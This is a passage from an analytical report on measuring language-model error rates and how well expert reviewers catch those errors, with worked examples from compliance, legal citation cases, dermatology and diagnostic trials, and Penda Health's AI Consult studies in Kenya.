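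Testers must also fix the number of cases in advance. A team that checks the results every day and stops when they look good will stop too early more often than the formula allows. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for teams that want to keep checking. They update an upper bound on the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure, and stop testing once the bound falls below a chosen threshold.

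### What happens over several answers?

A compliance file or a patient's care plan usually depends on more than one answer. If each answer is fully right 89% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that ten answers are all right is 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%. The uncertainty also grows, with the two ends of the score's Wilson interval giving chances of 14% and 52%. For all ten answers to be right 90% of the time, each would need to be right about 99% of the time.

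Errors are rarely independent, though. Suppose 90% of files concern familiar matters, on which the model is right 95% of the time, and 10% concern unfamiliar ones, on which it is right 35% of the time. Average accuracy is still 89%, but the chance that all ten answers in a file are right is 54%, compared with 31% if errors were independent. If each file's answers were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be 89%. The expected number of wrong answers is 1.1 per file in all three cases. Dependence concentrates them in fewer files, and whether that helps or hurts depends on whether staff can recognise those files.

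One error can also lead to others when later answers rely on earlier ones. A model that wrongly classifies a company as only a user of an AI system will probably list the wrong duties, deadlines and documents too.

Models tend to fail on the same questions, which weakens the popular safeguard of having a second model check the first. If their failures were independent, two models that each fail on 11% of questions would both fail on only 1.2%. On one of the AI Act questions, eight assistants received 45 fails in 48 judgments. The criterion demanded a clear "no" where the assistants wrote "not necessarily", and Virgolin and colleagues concede that it may partly reflect the question-writer's taste.

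Asking a model the same question again helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. The models' answers to each question were fairly consistent in the set about small tables of data, but varied more between attempts in the set about logical validity. Repetition would therefore expose more of the errors on the logical validity questions. A consistent error is more dangerous in a public service, because everyone who asks that question gets the same wrong answer.

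### How much does each error cost?

Accuracy treats all errors alike. Expected harm per answer is the sum, over all types of error, of how often each type occurs multiplied by what it costs:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i f_i \times c_i$$

The table compares two imaginary models that each make 110 errors in 1,000 answers. The costs are invented, but the proportions are plausible for compliance work.

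| Type of error | Cost of one | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the wrong paragraph | £20 | 100 | 60 |
| Omits a duty, so staff redo the work | £1,000 | 9 | 40 |
| Says that a duty doesn't apply when it does | £50,000 | 1 | 10 |
| **Expected harm per answer** | | **£61** | **£541** |

Both models are 89% accurate, but Model B causes about nine times as much harm. A 110-question test could easily fail to show this difference, because Model B has a one-in-three chance of making none of its most harmful errors on it.

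Even with 1,000 answers, the estimate for Model A is imprecise. Most of its expected harm comes from a single error, and the Wilson interval for one error in 1,000 runs from about 0.02% to 0.56%, so that error type alone could cost anything from £9 to £282 per answer. The costliest errors tend to be the rarest, so testers often know least about the errors that contribute most to expected harm. It makes more sense to test for these errors directly, with hundreds of cases designed to provoke them, than to enlarge a general test.

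### What if the cases in practice are harder?

A test average depends on the test's mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to correct for this. Testers divide the cases into types, measure the result for each type, and weight it by how often that type occurs in real operation.

This example uses the AI Act benchmark's failure rates by difficulty, averaged over eight assistants. The last column is an assumption about a company whose staff answer most easy questions themselves and ask the assistant the rest.

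| Type of question | Fully right | Share of the test | Assumed share in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83.4% | 31% | 10% |
| Medium | 84.2% | 53% | 30% |
| Hard | 69.2% | 16% | 60% |
| **Weighted average** | | **81.5%** | **75.1%** |

Accuracy falls by about six points, and the number of wrong answers rises by a third, although the assistants themselves haven't changed.

This correction depends on how good the categories are. The benchmark has just 18 hard questions, so the interval around one model's score on them would be about 40 points wide. Hard questions also have about twice as many criteria as easy ones, which gives a model more ways to fail. When Virgolin and colleagues adjusted for this, the link between difficulty and failure was no longer significant. On a science benchmark, NIST found that question-writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the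 questions were for models. Categories based on visible features of a case, such as missing documents or the number of laws involved, would probably work better. Weighting can't correct for types of cases that the test left out.

Tests commonly leave out questions for which none of the available answers is right. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) added such questions to CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the citation refers to. Demir replaced the correct holding with a wrong one in 31% of the 5,314 test passages and added "none of these" as an option. Accuracy fell by 9.9 to 18.7 percentage points, depending on the model. A lawyer looking for a precedent often doesn't know whether a suitable one exists, so the altered test is probably closer to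 legal research than the original.

### What does a model gain by declining to answer?

A model that can decline doubtful questions and pass them to a person may be safe to use even if its overall accuracy is too low. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the two standard measures. If a model answers C of N questions correctly and E incorrectly, and declines the rest, its coverage is (C + E)/N, the share of questions it answers. Its selective risk is E/(C + E), the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold for answering usually lowers both coverage and selective risk.

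*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) measured this trade-off in medicine. Li fine-tuned a model small enough to run on a laptop to read reports of randomised trials and decide whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. The test had 1,218 questions about 333 articles.

| Share of questions answered | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
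|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |
| Most confident 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| Most confident 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |

The 243 questions left out at 80% coverage contained 64 of the 89 errors. A person who reviewed only those would find an error in about one in four, which is a much better use of time than checking everything. The model made no errors at 35% coverage, but the 3/n rule only bounds its error rate there at 0.7%, and the true bound is looser because questions about the same article aren't independent. Li's task was also unusually tidy, with three possible answers and the evidence supplied, and the underlying model may have seen the public test labels in training.

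The method worked because the model's confidence was well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error. Testers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting them by group size. Li's model had a calibration error of 0.017, an average gap of under two percentage points. With calibration this good, a user who accepts only answers above 95% confidence can expect fewer than 5% of them to be wrong. If the model is overconfident, the same threshold lets through more errors than the user expects.

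To be useful in deciding what to check, a model's confidence must be calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that assigned 89% confidence to every answer and was right 89% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which answers to check.

When researchers simply asked general-purpose models how sure they were, the stated confidence often did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Performance of the Large Language Models* reports that, on a Chinese nurse licensing examination, DeepSeek V3 rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 33 of its 35 wrong answers and 199 of its 202 right ones. Discarding the answers rated below 8 would have cut the error rate from 14.8% to 14.2%. Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older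 Adults*, used GPT-4o to find drugs that emergency patients might safely stop taking. Letting it abstain when unsure helped only marginally, because its confidence was poorly calibrated.

Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical questions each. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third for accuracy and first for calibration. Average calibration error ranged from 0.041 in dermatology to 0.141 in social and preventive medicine, so a confidence threshold that works in one specialty may fail in another. These models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

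The problem persisted in Demir's legal test, which used models from 2026. When the correct holding was missing, six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of cases. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna's average stated confidence in its wrong choices was 0.91. Most of the six were inexpensive models, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might abstain more often.

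The most cautious system in the study was Jev, which is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of text. It chose a wrong holding in 30% of the cases where none was right, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, against under 8% for the text-generating models. Counting only these two kinds of error, Jev beats the best text-generating model if a wrong citation is more than roughly five to seven times as harmful as an unnecessary lookup. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of that ratio for legal research. It is surely well above seven for anything that goes before a judge.

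An organisation can limit the error rate without assuming that the model's confidence scores are accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets the threshold for accepting an answer using a separate collection of cases with known answers. For each possible threshold, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers, then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. This works with any confidence score, though a poor score will leave few questions for the model to answer. The error-rate guarantee no longer holds if the cases in practice differ from the collection.

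### What a test report must state

An accuracy figure alone supports almost none of these calculations. NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they report and what they assumed. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a paper by Princeton researchers, argues from more than 500 test runs of 14 models that evaluators should report reliability as well as accuracy. The table lists the minimum information needed for each calculation.

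| Calculation | What the report must state |
|---|---|
| Confidence interval | How many questions there were, how many the model got fully right, how testers chose them, and which ones share a document or case |
| Bound on a rare error | What counted as that error, how many cases could have revealed it, how reliably markers detect it, and whether testers fixed the number of cases in advance |
| Several answers in a row | Results for each question over repeated runs, so that readers can see which errors occur together |
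| Expected harm | The number of errors of each type |
| Different mix of cases | Results and number of questions for each type of case |
| Abstention | Error rates at several levels of coverage, on cases that testers did not use to set the threshold |

A file with one row per question, listing the type of case, the type of any error and the model's confidence, would provide most of the information needed to estimate an error rate in practice. In medicine, confidence is the item most likely to be missing. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration. The organisation has to supply its own mix of cases and judge how serious each error would be, since a test developer can't know either.

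## Does expert supervision catch the model's errors?

With a good test, an organisation can estimate how many wrong answers will reach its reviewers, but the reviewers won't correct all of them. In two experiments where the share can be calculated directly, doctors corrected only about a third of the errors or fewer. Reviewers also sometimes change correct answers, so supervision can introduce new errors.

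### The arithmetic of review

Three rates determine how many answers are still wrong after review: the model's error rate *e*, the detection rate *d* (the share of the model's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects), and the rate *h* at which the reviewer spoils correct output. Together they give the residual error:

$$\text{residual error} = e(1-d) + (1-e)h$$

The first term covers errors the reviewer misses, and the second covers correct answers the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models.

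| | Weaker model, alert reviewer | Stronger model, relaxed reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate (*e*) | 10% | 4% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 70% | 25% |
| Spoiling rate (*h*) | 1% | 1% |
| Errors missed per 1,000 answers | 30 | 30 |
| Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 answers | 9 | 9.6 |
| **Residual error** | **3.9%** | **4.0%** |

The stronger model makes fewer than half as many errors, but the organisation sends out just as many wrong answers because its reviewer checks less carefully. Out of 1,000 answers, she corrects ten wrong ones and makes nearly ten correct ones wrong, so the final error rate is barely below the model's own 4%.

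Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones. This means *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*h*, where *e* is the model's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors she catches and corrects, and *h* is the share of its correct answers she spoils. If she spoils 1% of correct answers, she has to catch more than 9% of the errors of a model that is wrong 10% of the time, more than 24% if it is wrong 4% of the time, and more than 99% if it is wrong 1% of the time. As models improve, reviewers who catch the same share of errors therefore have to be more careful about what they change.

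The formula treats every answer as either right or wrong, counts all errors equally, and assumes that a reviewer who notices an error also fixes it properly. It applies only if someone reviews every answer. When some errors are more serious than others, it makes sense to calculate separately for each type, because a reviewer may spot nearly every wrong paragraph number but miss most omitted duties.

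The riskiest assumption is that *d* and *h* stay the same when the model changes. A team that measured a detection rate of 70% on last year's model can't assume the same rate for a new one, which may make fewer but subtler errors. The detection rate also falls if the reviewer and the model fail on the same cases, as happens when one model checks another. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this argument about doctors who use language models.

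### How many errors do reviewers notice?

In the most direct measurement, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Between 13 and 15 of the doctors missed each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), so the detection rate was 25% to 35%. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reported that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. With errors in 22% of the drafts, these detection rates would leave at least 14% of the replies wrong, not counting any good drafts that the doctors introduced errors into.

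One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

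Doctors who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice, so if the whole loss came from the flawed cases, it was about 28 points per flawed case. The trial had no group without the model, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

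Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors who assess skin conditions to each answer 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. After answering each question, the doctors saw the answer of a retrieval system built on Llama 4 Scout, a downloadable model, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, then kept or changed their own.

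The 46 doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of them improved. The published counts are detailed enough to work out the outcome of all 736 decisions.

| Model's answer | Doctor's first answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 61 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 44 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **128** |

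The model was wrong in 92 decisions, an error rate of 12.5%. The doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those, a detection rate of 34%. In the 644 decisions where the model was right, the doctors gave 67 wrong answers, a spoiling rate of 10%. The residual error was 17.4%, much lower than the doctors' unaided 29.2% but higher than the 12.5% they would have achieved by accepting every answer from the model.

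The detection rate was low in large part because the doctors tended to err on the same decisions as the model. Their first answers were wrong in 48% of the decisions where the model was wrong, but in only 27% of those where it was right. They corrected none of the 44 shared errors, so the detection rate would have been only 52% even if every doctor had kept every correct first answer.

Citations may have made some errors harder to reject, even though they should help with checking. Doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they judged that a passage supported the model's wrong answer, compared with two of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small. The researchers also didn't vary the citations at random, so doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in the passages.

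There is also some evidence that doctors in real clinics don't just copy what a model gives them. In the randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers trained an algorithm to distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the algorithm did little better than chance. But this result doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

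### What if the model is better than the reviewer?

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the usual resources, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on the same cases than the doctors who didn't have it.

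Later trials found more benefit from assistance. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors answered questions about treatment and tests in five cases from real patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they didn't necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026).

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases and scoring from the 2024 trial. Its 70 doctors worked with a version of GPT-4 that showed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with theirs. Average scores were 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the model, depending on whether the doctor or the model went first. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores. Among doctors who answered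 before they saw the model's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Experiments outside medicine show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when the person was stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

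*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer to about the 70th percentile. But they scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results measure that shortfall, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and the results varied widely. The better performer in each experiment was also identified only afterwards, whereas an employer has to choose in advance.

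An employer could reasonably question keeping the check, because accepting every answer from the model in the dermatology experiment would have prevented more than a quarter of the errors that remained. Under the break-even rule, the case for dropping the check gets stronger as models improve, and the models in these trials are now several generations old.

The argument is sound for questions like those in that experiment, where all the facts are on the page and one option is correct. Chanda and colleagues also used only questions for which the system had found enough evidence, which favours the model. In the GPT-4 trials, someone had already examined the patient and written up the findings, so "the model alone" still depended on a doctor's work. The Oxford study showed how much worse models perform without that work. The GPT-4 trials also gave points for listing evidence for and against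 each diagnosis, so a lead of 16 points doesn't mean 16 more correct diagnoses in every 100 cases. None of these doctors were treating real patients, unlike the doctors in trials in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics.

The results support changing how people review more than they support removing the review. In 61 of the 67 decisions that doctors spoiled in the dermatology experiment, they had kept a wrong first answer after seeing the right one. An employer could let reviewers overrule the model only when they can cite a source. This would probably lower the spoiling rate, but it might also stop some reviewers from acting on a correct hunch, so the employer would need to measure both effects.

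### Fabricated citations in court

The best-known failures of expert supervision come from court cases. In Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury suit against an airline, two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court challenged them, they initially stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name was on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for "doubling down", as well as for the original error.

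Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about invented material. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve unassisted use by people who represented themselves. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

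Experienced lawyers are among those who have filed invented citations. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response during an internet search. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite made-up precedents again, and then did so "at the end of the very next sentence", as Scientific American reported. Lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they file, and anyone can look up whether a case exists, so the most likely explanation is that nobody checked these citations.

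Charlotin's count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. 800 cases would be one in 1,250 if the total were one million, and one in 62,500 if it were 50 million. The 800 is also an undercount. With a few exceptions, the database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those no court mentioned in a decision. It also leaves out fakes that lawyers caught before filing, so it can't show how well lawyers check.

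Tests of legal research tools can measure an error rate because the total number of answers is known. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those were the tools' error rates at the time, before any lawyer had checked the answers. Even with a complete count of fake citations in court filings, we couldn't use these rates to calculate how often lawyers catch errors, because the test questions differ from the work lawyers do for filings.

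New cases in the database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. He may well be right about invented cases, but other errors seem to be taking their place. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks describes tests by Harvey in which briefs by the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Judges are less likely to notice such errors, so few will reach the database.

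### When does checking work?

Checking is easiest when the reviewer can compare the output with a source. A lawyer can look up a citation in CourtListener, a free database of court records, and software can check every citation in a brief against the more than 18 million in the database. Hicks points out that this establishes only that a case exists. Someone still has to read the case to see if it supports the argument, and a citator, a service that tracks later decisions, can flag a case that another court has overturned. Only a lawyer who knows the client is likely to spot a harmful concession. A reviewer could therefore catch nearly all the invented cases in a brief but very few of the harmful concessions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

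Checking and correcting the model's work must also take less time than doing the work without it. Suppose a doctor needs 20 minutes to write a letter, 10 minutes to check a draft and another 30 minutes to repair a bad one. The drafts save time only if fewer than a third of them need repair. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors at a rural health system, and concluded that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing a reply. If management has already counted the expected time savings as extra capacity, reviewers will be tempted to skim.

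Reviewers need independent knowledge as well as time, especially to notice omissions. Non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than their senior colleagues do, according to the same review of medical education. Organisations that assign checking to their lowest-paid staff may therefore miss more errors.

Breast screening meets several of these conditions, since trained readers have the image in front of them and a narrow question to answer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised almost 106,000 women to standard reading by two people or to reading with AI support. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut reading workload by 44%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. The trial is evidence that supervised AI can work well, but the AI analysed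 images and wasn't a language model, so the result doesn't show that a doctor will catch errors in a written draft.

Errors also have to be common enough to keep reviewers alert. The experiments probably overstate how well reviewers catch rarer errors, because the advice was wrong in half the cases for the doctors who received flawed recommendations in Pakistan, in 22% of the draft messages, and in 12.5% of the dermatology decisions. A reviewer who sees one error in every 100 drafts has far less reason to keep looking. Reviewers also check less when nobody seems to care about errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research in which service workers failed to validate AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

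An organisation can keep reviewers alert, and measure their detection rate, by planting known errors among the real drafts. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 70%, with a Wilson interval of 56% to 81%. Across that interval, if the model gets 4% of answers wrong and the reviewer makes 1% of correct answers wrong, between 1.7% and 2.7% of answers would be wrong after review. The planted errors must resemble the model's real errors, and someone has to remove any that reviewers miss before the drafts go out.

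### Do reviewers lose the skill to check?

Reviewers gain their independent knowledge partly by doing the work, much of which a model may take over. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy and doesn't involve a language model. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. They compared 795 colonoscopies from before the introduction with 648 from afterwards, all done without the AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for this fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

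The rate fell at every centre, though by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. Neither the doctors nor the patients were randomised, so changes in patient mix or workload could account for some of the decline. Sánchez considers the finding a signal that needs further study.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but only the improvement during AI use was significant after adjustment for differences between patients. The results for experienced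 doctors are consistent with a modest loss of skill, but probably not with one as large as in the Polish study. The trial is less informative about inexperienced doctors because some of them did very few procedures after the AI was removed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring.

No comparable trial seems to exist for lawyers or compliance staff who review a language model's drafts. They may be at greater risk than the colonoscopists, who still had to examine every patient themselves while using the AI. A compliance officer who only reads drafts may go months without working through a statute from the beginning. Repeating the planted-error test each year, with errors of similar difficulty, would show whether her detection rate was falling. If it was, having her do an occasional case without the model would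 help show whether she had lost skill or was paying less attention.

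## Does the model's place in the workflow change the result?

In most of the experiments on supervision, a model produced an answer and a doctor had to find its errors. A clinic can reverse these roles, so that the clinician does the work and the model looks for errors. Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model this way since 2024. Doctors who read the clinics' notes found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool, but a randomised trial did not show that patients did better.

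### How AI Consult works

Penda's clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of the care is provided by clinical officers, who are licensed and complete three years of training followed by a year of supervised practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built AI Consult, a tool to check these officers' decisions. The first version gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's own reviewers examined 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

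The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically inside the patient record. When the clinician fills in a key field (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model's instructions include a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and needs no response. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, though she can leave her decision unchanged. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient didn't need.

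Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the model's feedback right. It first called the model only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also relaxed the rule for red alerts, because early versions flagged too many gaps in patients' histories and clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them. Missing vital signs always trigger a red alert.

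### The 2025 study and how Penda won clinicians over

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

At first the tool changed little. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's final alert on some part of the visit was still red. For comparison, the software also ran for clinicians without the tool, logging alerts but not showing them. Both groups started at 35–40%, so the clinicians who had the tool were either not seeing the alerts or not acting on them.

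Penda's staff watched clinicians use the software and found that replies came too slowly, so they rewrote it to respond in under three seconds on average. In March they began a campaign in which a respected colleague in each clinic coached the others, and each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. Penda also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicine. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

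| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction from March (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The headline results, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, come from the period after the campaign began. The campaign probably helped, but the faster software and a month's practice may explain some of the improvement. The intervals for the two periods also overlap.

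These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 50%, compared with 57%.

Clinicians with the tool may also have learned from it. The share of their visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall among clinicians without the tool. This suggests a gain in skill, unlike the loss in the Polish colonoscopy study, although some clinicians may simply have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

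The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it is not a reason to dismiss the result.

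Two deaths during the study show how much depends on whether the advice reaches the clinician. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool, though the software was running silently and had logged several red alerts about the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who did have it. The model had recommended oxygen, but this was in the first month, when red alerts didn't appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

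### The randomised trial of patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) tested whether patients recover better when clinicians use an almost identical version of the tool. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in telephoned on days 3 and 14. Treatment failure meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which reports counted as treatment failures.

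Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw results are slightly better for the group without the tool, but the adjusted result is better for the group with it. This is probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while another contributed 401 without it and 1,088 with it. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it isn't statistically significant either.

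The panel rated 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to those with the tool. The odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). But Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in more specific measures, namely correct antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions, and the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost $0.04. Patients were equally satisfied, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, without the extra three minutes seen in the earlier study.

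The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4%. Much of the tool's possible benefit was probably lost because clinicians often did not fully follow sound alerts, much as participants in the Oxford study left sound advice from the conversation out of their final answers.

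### How can decisions improve and outcomes stay the same?

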